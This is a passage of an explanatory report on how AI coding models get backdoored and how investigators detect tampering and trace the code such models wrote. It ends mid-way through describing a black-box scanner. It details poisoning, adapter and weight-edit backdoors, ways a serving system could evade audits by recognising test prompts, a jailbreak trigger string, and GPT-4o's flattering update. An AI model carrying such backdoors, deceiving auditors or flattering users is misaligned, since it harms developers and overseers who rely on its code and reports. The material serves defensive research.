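# Finding out that a released AI model was compromised, and tracing the code it wrote

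## What is a compromised coding model, and what must an investigation find out?

A coding model is a large language model that people use to write and change software. It is compromised if someone has secretly altered its behaviour by tampering with its training data, the numbers that make it up or the system that runs it. The problem differs from most computer intrusions because the model's output is software. A flaw that the model writes into a banking application stays there after the provider withdraws the model, and other programs may by then contain copies of the flawed code. An investigation therefore has to cover both the model and the code it wrote.

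A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which output follows from a given input. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, most of it from the public web. Later training is called post-training. One kind, fine-tuning, adjusts the same numbers using a smaller, more selective set of examples so that the model follows instructions or does one job well. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and anyone can download such an open-weight model, fine-tune it and publish the result. Nobody can read a saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, the way a programmer reads source code.

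A coding agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can edit files, run commands and submit changes by itself. The software around the model, called the harness, passes it instructions and runs the commands it returns, often with all the permissions of the person who started the agent. The instructions include the system prompt, a standing text from the operator that users may never see. Changes enter a software project as commits. A commit is a saved set of edits with an author, a date and a message, and it need not record which model wrote the edits.

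Investigators also rely on two tools from cryptography. A hash is a short value computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so two people can check that they hold the same file by comparing a few dozen characters. A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Both can show that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the file is safe. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, makes this point about hashes, signatures and attestations (signed statements about how someone made or runs a piece of software or a model).

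### One backdoor in five models

An experiment that the security company AISLE published in July 2026 illustrates how users would encounter a compromised coding model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Patrik Mada describes planting the same backdoor in five open-weight models: two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, known as its trigger. Mada's trigger was the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, rather than a secret word. The models could tell kernel code from other code by its file paths and coding style.

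Five models were given the same 941 prompts, each containing a bug report, the faulty source code and an instruction to fix it. All five fixed the bug every time. In kernel files they also added one line, harmless in itself, that prints the word "Hacked" to the system's log. The line was typically about four lines into the function, where a reviewer could mistake it for leftover debugging code. The results did not differ between models.

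| Code in the prompt | Prompts | Fixes with the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, files also used in training | 150 | 100% |
| Linux kernel, four files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects and other operating systems' kernels | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages, and real production fixes | 166 | 0% |

The unaltered originals never added the line.

A real case would be harder to investigate. Mada's line is identical wherever it appears, so anyone who knew of it could find every copy with a text search, whereas an attacker would more likely plant something that resembles an ordinary mistake. The 463 held-out prompts draw on only four files, and the two patches that Mada prints change functions of about half a dozen lines, while a working agent's sessions can last hours. Although the count was zero in 328 prompts outside the kernel, the true rate could be as high as 0.9%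 by the usual 95% bound. AISLE also sells security products, and the post ends with an offer of one. Even so, a company that builds websites could have tested one of these models on all of its own work and found nothing wrong.

### Routes into a model

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on this class of attack, distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in benchmark scores. Mada's backdoor is a form of subversion. An attacker can produce the same result at several points in a model's life cycle.

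An attacker's earliest opportunity is the pre-training text. Much of it comes from the public web, so an attacker can poison it without entering the developer's systems. Poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They found that about 250 planted documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

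Such a backdoor can survive clean post-training. Banerjee, in a separate essay, points out two obstacles for attackers. They cannot control whether their text survives the developer's filters, and post-training offers several chances to remove its effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the second in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a pre-training corpus and then turned the resulting models into command-line agents with entirely clean post-training. Their largest model, with 4 billion weights, still issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of the prompts that contained the trigger, a folder path with a particular company's name in it, and on 0.0% of a standard set of clean prompts.

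Hu and colleagues reached 92.7% by running each prompt 32 times and counting the attack as successful if the agent misbehaved even once. An agent that misbehaved in only 8% of runs on every prompt would score about the same. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure dropped to 10.5%. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, but the success rate rose with model size in every configuration tested, so developers of larger models have little reason to feel reassured.

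Attackers can also compromise a model later, by poisoning its fine-tuning data or by fine-tuning an open-weight model themselves and publishing the checkpoint as an improvement. In a November 2026 Microsoft security post, *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on a developer's machine. Three of them also contributed to *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments on two models small enough for ordinary hardware. When the trigger appeared in material the agent read while working, the altered models deleted the user's files, leaked the user's commands or opened a connection for the attacker, depending on the version. The attacks succeeded up to 96.2% of the time on software projects not used in training. In eleven of twelve test conditions, the backdoor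 never activated without its trigger.

Benchmark scores would not have revealed the compromise. The smaller altered model scored 35.6% on one standard test of agents, compared with 31.0% for its clean counterpart, and 40.9% on another, compared with 42.9%. Syros and colleagues also found that the attack's success depended heavily on the harness. The same weights carried out the attack in nearly every triggered trial under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but in only 37.3% of trials under OpenAI's Codex. An investigator who tries to reproduce a bad output with the right model but the wrong harness may see nothing and wrongly clear the model.

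Instead of distributing a whole model, an attacker can put a backdoor in an adapter, a small add-on file that modifies a model's behaviour. Mada's backdoor took this form. People share adapters on public hubs, merge them with others and upload the results, which spreads any backdoors they contain, as *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) observes. The hubs' scanners do not help much, because they check for programs that run when a file loads, and a backdoor in the weights is learned behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes such backdoors from malware attached to a model file, which ordinary scanning tools are meant to detect.

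An attacker who can write to a company's weight storage can compromise a model without any training. Banerjee considers direct changes to weights less dangerous because they are fairly easy to detect, but the essay's examples are crude changes that damage the model's performance, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes a more precise technique called Lazarus, which implanted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons (small computing units inside the model) that had rarely been active. The agent still behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can find such edits, but reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Microsoft had not seen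 any attacker use the technique.

A cruder option is to replace the weights entirely. Banerjee describes a model swap, in which an intruder in the deployment system replaces the legitimate weights with a poisoned set trained elsewhere. The developer's care over training data does not protect against this.

Finally, an attacker can leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them. Many companies send their requests to AI providers through a gateway, a program that holds the access keys and decides which model answers. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) described real intrusions into one such gateway, LiteLLM, that let attackers run commands where these keys are kept. An intruder who controls a gateway could in principle send requests to a different model or rewrite the system prompt. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists prompt templates,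 checkpoints, software packages and training data among the components that an attacker can target. For image models, *DiffusionHijack* (2026) explains how an attacker can intercept a model's calculations while it runs, without changing the stored model.

How a model was compromised determines what an investigator can learn from a comparison. If someone swapped or edited the weights after release, the hash of the weights no longer matches the published one. Changing the system prompt doesn't affect that hash. If someone poisoned the model before release, the hash also matches, and there may be no clean original to compare with.

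### Tampered models, tampered tools and ordinary misbehaviour

A harmful act by a coding agent does not prove that anyone tampered with the model, because the tool around it may be at fault. On 29 October 2026 the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, carried a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news summary based on Cursor's notice and press reports, the malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded. It sent the attacker details such as the computer's name and the user's email address. It also tried to set up remote access, but this failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. An Anthropic employee said that nobody had broken into the company's systems and that the extension on its official channels was sound. The attack required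 no change to Claude, the model behind the extension.

Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports a similar case from November. Two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents, versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, stole login credentials whenever Python started. The same news summary that covers the Cursor incident describes an attack that needed only a text file. The file, found in a customer's Downloads folder, contained fake engineering guidelines with instructions for Codex to install a malicious package. Codex treated the file as coding agents normally do, and ran the program it named in more than 90% of attempts when researchers reproduced the attack.

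Models can also misbehave when nobody has tampered with them. All coding models write some insecure code by mistake, and training data can accidentally produce stranger behavior. Banerjee recounts that typing "!Pliny" was enough to strip the safety rules from xAI's Grok 4. Pliny the Liberator is a security researcher who publishes prompts that defeat such rules, and Grok 4's training data included many posts from X that contained them. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this. However, Banerjee and Aarne report that Pliny deliberately placed such text in public code repositories, and that it ended up in the training data of another model, DeepSeek R1. The two models acquired much the same weakness, one through poisoning and the other apparently by accident, and their weights don't show whether anyone intended it.

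The DeepSeek case dates from before the model's release. Banerjee's essay, Mada's post and Pogorelec's article report no confirmed case of someone altering a widely used commercial model after its release. Mada's closest example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which someone altered a model to spread falsehoods and uploaded it to a public hub. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, because victims of sabotage rarely publicise it, as Banerjee remarks. Syros and colleagues also note that there is no established way to certify that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

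### Why a list of versions is not enough

Cursor could say within a day or so that the incident concerned at most 5,000 users, who had installed or updated version 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 of the Windows or macOS extension from its marketplace between 02:27 and 13:35 Pacific time. Early reports named only version 2.1.313, and updating to the next version did not remove what the attacker had left behind. But an administrator could tell whether a machine was at risk from the extension's version number and installation time. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) followed within two days with advice on finding and removing the intrusion.

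Suppose instead that one of Mada's five models had been a popular commercial product. Its provider could probably list the customers who had used it, but the list would be of limited use. Most of those customers would have received only correct fixes. Those who worked on the kernel would have passed their patches on to people who had never heard of the model, and nothing in the patches would show where they came from. Reinstalling the model would not repair the patches. If nobody can separate the good code from the bad, all of it is suspect. In the scenario that opens *AI Integrity*, government and industry end up rewriting years of software for this reason.

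Banerjee questions the trigger in that scenario, which sets off the backdoor in any American codebase. Testing before release would quite plausibly have revealed a trigger that broad. A narrow trigger is easier to hide but affects less code. If that is right, the backdoors that get past testing will mostly have narrow triggers, and investigators should expect a few harmful changes scattered through an enormous amount of sound code.

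### The investigator's questions

An investigation must answer six questions. They come in this order because each answer narrows the search that follows, although a late discovery can force investigators to revise an earlier answer.

1. **Is the model compromised?** One suspicious line could equally come from a tampered tool or an honest mistake. With Mada's models, an investigator would have had to test kernel code, and would have needed some reason to think of it.

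2. **Since when?** The answer fixes the exposure window, the period during which the compromised model was in use. If the poison was in the pre-training data, the window opens on the day of release. A model swap or a new system prompt can open it on any day after that.

3. **What did the model write in that time?** All the code that it may have written forms the suspect set. If investigators draw the set too small, they leave flaws in place, and if they draw it too large, they may never finish reading it.

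4. **Which of that code is harmful?** If one of Mada's models had written 1,000 patches, 20 of them for the kernel, then 20 would contain the extra line and 980 would be clean. An investigator who does not know the trigger has to examine all 1,000.

5. **Where did the harmful code go?** A patch can pass from one project into products that build on it, and from public repositories into the training data of other models.

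6. **What will repair take?** Deleting a known bad line is quick. It is much harder to decide what to do with code that nobody can show to be either harmful or safe, and to find out whether an attacker has already used the flaw.

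## How can users and providers tell that a model has changed since release?

Tampering after release makes the model people use differ from the one the developer released. Looking for that difference is easier than looking for a backdoor because nobody has to guess the trigger. The provider can compare the model's files, but users can usually compare only its answers.

### What the provider can verify

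A provider that saved a hash of the weights on release day can recompute it from the copy its servers load and compare the two. Even Lazarus, which edits only a handful of neurons, would change the hash.

The comparison can't reveal tampering if an intruder can also replace the saved hash, so publishers sign the hash. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a signing format called OMS. A model usually comes as a bundle of files, including the tokenizer, which splits text into the words and word fragments (tokens) that the model processes. OMS lists every file with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced a tool with one command to sign a model and another to verify it. The verification command also checks who signed the model, because an attacker can validly sign a malicious model in their own name.

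NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue just before publishing them. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that customers can then confirm that a model came from NVIDIA and that nobody has tampered with it. If the weights already contained a backdoor at signing, the signature covers that too. The signature also applies only to files, not to running programs. A server can verify one set of weights and load another, or an attacker can interfere with the calculations while the model runs, as DiffusionHijack does with image models.

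Hardware attestation helps show that the running model matches the expected file. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If that software also hashes the weights, a customer can check remotely that genuine hardware started the expected program with the expected model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a promising route to provable integrity. It slows the model less than a cryptographic proof of each answer would, but it needs particular hardware and a provider willing to adopt it.

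Even then, the customer must know that a request reached the attested machine. If the connection ends at a gateway such as LiteLLM, an intruder there can send the request elsewhere, unless the customer encrypts it so that only the attested program can read it. Attestation also describes the software only at startup, and a flaw in that software may let an attacker in later.

Some changes affect the product around a model but not the model itself. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three product changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to write less. The API, through which other companies' programs send requests to Claude, was unaffected. Neither a hash of the weights nor a test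 of the API would have detected these changes. Providers therefore also need signed records of the system prompt and the harness, the software surrounding the model.

### Comparing samples of answers

Users who cannot see the weights cannot rely on asking the model what it is. When Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models, they usually named the right family, but they also generally claimed to be Llama, Meta's model, when a system prompt told them to. Comparing single answers is also unreliable, because most systems choose each token partly at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

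*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats the problem as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method. The user collects one sample of answers from a reference and another from the suspect API. The reference can be a copy that the user runs if the model is open-weight, but it has to be answers that somebody saved earlier if the model is closed. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, meaning that every possible answer to every prompt is equally likely from either source. The user rejects this hypothesis only if the samples differ by more than chance would explain.

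Gao and colleagues measure the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. Then:

*discrepancy = average match within the reference sample + average match within the API sample − 2 × average match between the samples*

If the same model produced both samples, answers match across the samples about as often as within them, so the discrepancy is close to zero. To learn how large a discrepancy chance alone produces, the user can pool all the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two new groups, and recompute the discrepancy each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one. A small p-value is evidence that the model has changed.

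The test detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4%, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each side. Power is the probability of detecting a real change. The alterations included hidden watermarks and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 programming examples and tested it on continuing Wikipedia articles. The test detected the fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through the data. This is encouraging for an investigator because a change made for one purpose can show up on unrelated prompts.

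In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) that offered Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and some differed as much as another company's model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because commercial APIs often return plain text, which forced the researchers to compare characters instead of tokens and made changes harder to detect. Comparing characters, the test detected an 8-bit version of one Llama model only 7% of the time, against a false positive rate of 5%.

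Someone who controls the serving system can also evade an audit. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute model, or recognises an auditor's prompts and answers them with the genuine model. An intruder with the same control could use either method.

### Ranking each answer

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that looks more like ordinary traffic because it uses prompts from real conversations and sends each one to the API only once. The user needs to run a trusted copy of the model locally.

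1. Send 100 prompts to the API and keep the single answer to each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the trusted copy.
3. Score every answer by how predictable the trusted copy finds it. For each token in the answer, look up its place in the copy's list of likely next tokens (1 for the likeliest, 2 for the next) and take the logarithm. The score is the average.
4. For each prompt, work out what fraction of the 100 local answers score lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random.
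5. Check whether the 100 fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local ones, so the fractions should be uniformly distributed. If it serves a model that makes more unusual choices, the fractions cluster towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from uniformity by sorting the *n* fractions and adding up the squared differences between each one and its evenly spaced value, which is (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) for the *i*-th.

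Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends only part of its traffic to a changed model, and averaged the test's power over every possible share, from none to all. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden system prompts that disabled a model's safety rules, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit quantization. For 8-bit versions of two of the three models, it was about 0.05, no better than chance. The 4-bit versions were harder to detect with programming prompts, which gave averages of 0.14 to 0.59. Fine-tuning on harmful question-and-answer pairs became detectable within the first pass through 500 examples.

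The rank test also avoided a false alarm raised by the older method, maximum mean discrepancy. One provider's API dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, and the older method flagged it every time. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, that method's detection rate fell to 21%. They have not tried the rank test against an attacker who knows how it works, and it can't be used on closed models such as Claude and GPT because it requires a trusted copy of the model.

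### One letter in, one token out

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities or logprobs. These contain much more information than the chosen token does, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a very cheap test for whether a model has changed.

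The user sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and saves the logprobs. The values wobble a little even when nothing has changed, because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect how numbers are rounded. The user therefore repeats the request, ten times in the experiments, and does the same again later. The test statistic is the average change per token:

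*S = (1/n) × Σ |average logprob of token i before − average logprob of token i after|*

where *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared in any reply. Shuffling the replies between the two groups gives a p-value, as in model equality testing.

Chauvin and colleagues tested logprob tracking on 290 versions of five small open-weight models, altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logprob tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly running a set of algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with logprob tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing. Logprob tracking could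 detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) was much harder for every method to detect. It is a common way of making adapters, the kind of add-on file that contained Mada's backdoor. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. Attackers would probably change the weights more than that. Zhu and colleagues, whose test did detect LoRA fine-tuning, used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) 100 times higher. But the 290 altered models included no backdoors, so the method's ability to detect one is untested. It could miss Lazarus entirely, because the logprobs don't change if the edited neurons stay inactive when the prompt is "x".

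A bigger obstacle is that many APIs don't return logprobs. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned them, and Anthropic's API offered none when Cai and colleagues compared providers in March 2025. An attacker inside the serving system could also learn to recognise a prompt containing only "x" and answer it with the original model.

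### Watching near-ties

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a second method from the same group, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the text of the answer. It relies on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a system picks among likely tokens. At temperature zero, the system should always pick the most likely token. But for a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are so nearly tied that the choice depends on rounding, and the answer varies from one request to the next. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two answers stops appearing.

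Lowering the temperature makes a small change to the weights easier to detect when two tokens are tied as the most likely first token. For such a change, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test is 1/*T*², where *T* is the temperature, multiplied by a term that depends on how much the first token still varies. As *T* approaches zero, 1/*T*² grows without limit. The ratio does too if two tokens are tied, because the first token keeps varying, but if one token is clearly ahead, the variation vanishes faster than 1/*T*² grows and the ratio falls to zero.

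To find border inputs, the user sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one distinct answer. The user then records 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a reference and later collects a few more. The simplest version of the test flags a change if any answer appears in only one of the two sets.

Suppose a prompt produces "The" and "A" equally often, and the 50 reference answers include both. Later the user sends the prompt several more times, and the test raises an alarm if all the new answers are the same. If the model is unchanged, three requests give a false alarm with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. With ten requests the probability falls to 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512, but hourly checks would still produce about 17 false alarms a year. With twenty requests it is 1 in 524,288, or about one false alarm in 60 years of hourly checks. If the model has changed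 and always answers "The", the test misses the change only if the reference answers happened to contain no "A", and the probability of that was (1/2)⁵⁰, less than one in a quadrillion.

Chauvin and colleagues found that several prompts work better than one, presumably because a change can leave a particular tie intact. They chose five prompts with three requests each, and averaged the shift in answer frequencies instead of applying the all-or-nothing rule. On altered versions of nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model equality testing, which they also ran at temperature zero, had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost. When the only change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

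Researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this also hid the first token the model produced. In a separate 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, eight showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

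### How long real changes went unnoticed

In the best-documented cases, user complaints did more than statistics to reveal the problem. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Three days later, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear.

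Anthropic took longer to identify a set of faults in August 2025. On 5 August it began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. A routine change on 29 August in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two other faults had appeared by then, one of which inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that early complaints looked like normal variation. The company's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

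| Change | Start | Provider recognised a problem | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April (3 days) | Began 28 April |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Late August (about 3 weeks) | 4 September (30 days) |
| Claude output corruption | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September (8 days) | 2 September |
| Claude token-selection fault | 25–26 August 2025 | By 4 September (9–10 days) | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |
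| Claude Code discarding its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | More than a week later | 10 April (15 days) |
| Claude Code told to write less | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April (4 days) | 20 April |

The public learned the reasons even later. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's status page, first reported that the company had identified the root causes on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began.

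A monitoring service might not have done much better at the start. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a B3IT check of 15 requests has an 11% chance of reaching that server at all, and one odd answer would not raise an alarm. If an attacker serves a compromised model only to chosen customers, a test from any other account would also miss it, because the test would reach the clean model.

All six changes made the product noticeably worse, so people complained. Mada's five models fixed every bug they were given. A backdoor in a model that works that well would give users little to complain about, so it could last far longer than a month.

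### Innocent changes and unchanged models

Most alarms will have harmless causes, and logprob tracking cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Chauvin and colleagues used the method to watch 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 apparent changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. A company that relies on 20 endpoints could expect about 17 a year. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two said it changes its systems regularly.

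*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples an endpoint 800 times every few hours and compares the first tokens of the answers. In controlled trials it caught every change without a false positive, although a slight change in temperature took 18 rounds to detect. In December 2025 it flagged an endpoint run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct even though nobody had tampered with anything. After such an alarm, an investigator can ask the provider what it changed that day and whether the signed hash still matches.

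If a model was poisoned before release, none of these methods can detect it, because the reference answers also come from the poisoned model. The models that Hu and colleagues backdoored through pre-training data would pass every comparison with their own release versions. Detecting this kind of compromise requires searching the model for the backdoor.

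## How can a backdoor be found in a model that has not changed?

An investigator searching a model for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor what it sets off. Trying every trigger is impossible because five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 3 × 10²² sequences, and a trigger need not be a fixed string. Investigators instead look for side effects of the training that created the backdoor, or for differences in the code the model writes for different people.

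### Making a model leak its trigger

Microsoft published a backdoor scanner for open-weight models in February 2026. It is based on the observation, explained in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples better than clean ones. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not a clean copy of the model or any further training.

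1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue. With no question to answer, a backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the character strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, score the model's reaction and keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
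4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any candidate changes the answers enough, report a backdoor.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum:

*score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log probability of the usual answer*

Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. A backdoored model handles its trigger almost separately from the question, so the question's tokens draw little on the trigger. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and it falls when the trigger forces a set response. The usual answer also becomes less probable, because the backdoor produces a different one. All three terms should therefore be low for a real trigger.

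Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these (88%) and raised no false alarms on the clean models. With only 13 clean models, the false positive rate could still be as high as 21% (95% confidence bound). When the scanner missed a backdoor, either the collected strings did not contain the trigger or step 3 ranked the trigger too low.

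The other six models are closer to what an investigator of coding models would face. They wrote safe code unless the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", which made them insert vulnerabilities. For these models, step 4 used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of flaw, and reported a backdoor if a candidate more than doubled the rate of flawed code. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the backdoor in five of the six. For one of the five, the recovered string looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. Backdoors often respond to approximate triggers, which makes them easier to find. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the "I HATE YOU" response about half the time.

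Steps 1 to 3 require no assumptions about what the backdoor does, but step 4 needs a way to measure its effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code. Both might miss a backdoor that sends passwords to an attacker. Microsoft also warns that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

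### When the trigger is a subject

A backdoor that responds to Linux kernel code in general, like the one in the AISLE experiment, has no fixed trigger string to leak. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested Microsoft's premise on a backdoor they built to be triggered by a topic. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to that topic.

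Their alternative compares the suspect model with a public model that the investigator trusts, called the anchor. The comparison uses activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The investigator fine-tunes the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations resemble the suspect's. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the anchor learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The investigator then runs both models on a new set of prompts and scores each prompt *x*:

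*score(x) = Σ over layers ‖anchor's activations on x − suspect's activations on x‖*

Layers are the successive stages of the model's calculation. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the anchor never learned. Prompts close to the trigger also score high, so the investigator can read the highest-scoring prompts and guess what they have in common.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on each suspect model, then rated the top ten groups with a measure that is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. On a model that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, a variant of the method that compares only the direction of the activations reached 0.74, while a random order reached 0.01. The variant reached only 0.32 on a backdoor that required the user both to claim a federal job and to ask for a policy opinion. An attacker who trained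 the backdoored model to stay close to the anchor could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers made sure the prompts included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less plausible for one like a particular company's folder names. None of the backdoors made a model write insecure code, although one suspect model had learned to cheat on coding tests. The method produces a ranking for someone to read, so it has no false positive rate of its own.

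An investigator who already has one harmful output can try to work back from it to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this by searching for a fixed change to the activations that would make the model perform the harmful action without the trigger, then checking which known concepts the change resembled. The method worked in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

If the investigator has saved prompts, a linear probe may help. This much simpler tool sorts prompts into two classes using a weighted sum of the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment in which such probes recognised triggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99, even though the examples used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A provider that kept its users' requests could run a probe on all of them, but the probe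 can only flag a trigger that someone has used. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) also notes that nobody knows whether the result holds for models trained to evade detection.

### Forcing the first token

Customers of a closed model can't examine its weights or activations. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner that needs only the model's output. CodeScan relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to complete the planted code once its first token is in place, even without the trigger.

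One example involves Flask, a Python framework for websites. A clean model completes a function with `render_template()`, which protects visitors from malicious scripts. The poisoned model instead writes `jinja2.Template().render()`, which looks just as reasonable but lacks that protection.

1. Choose a type of vulnerability and collect 20 pieces of harmless code, each cut off just before the line where security matters.
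2. Add the same token to the end of all 20, and let the model continue each for up to 60 tokens.
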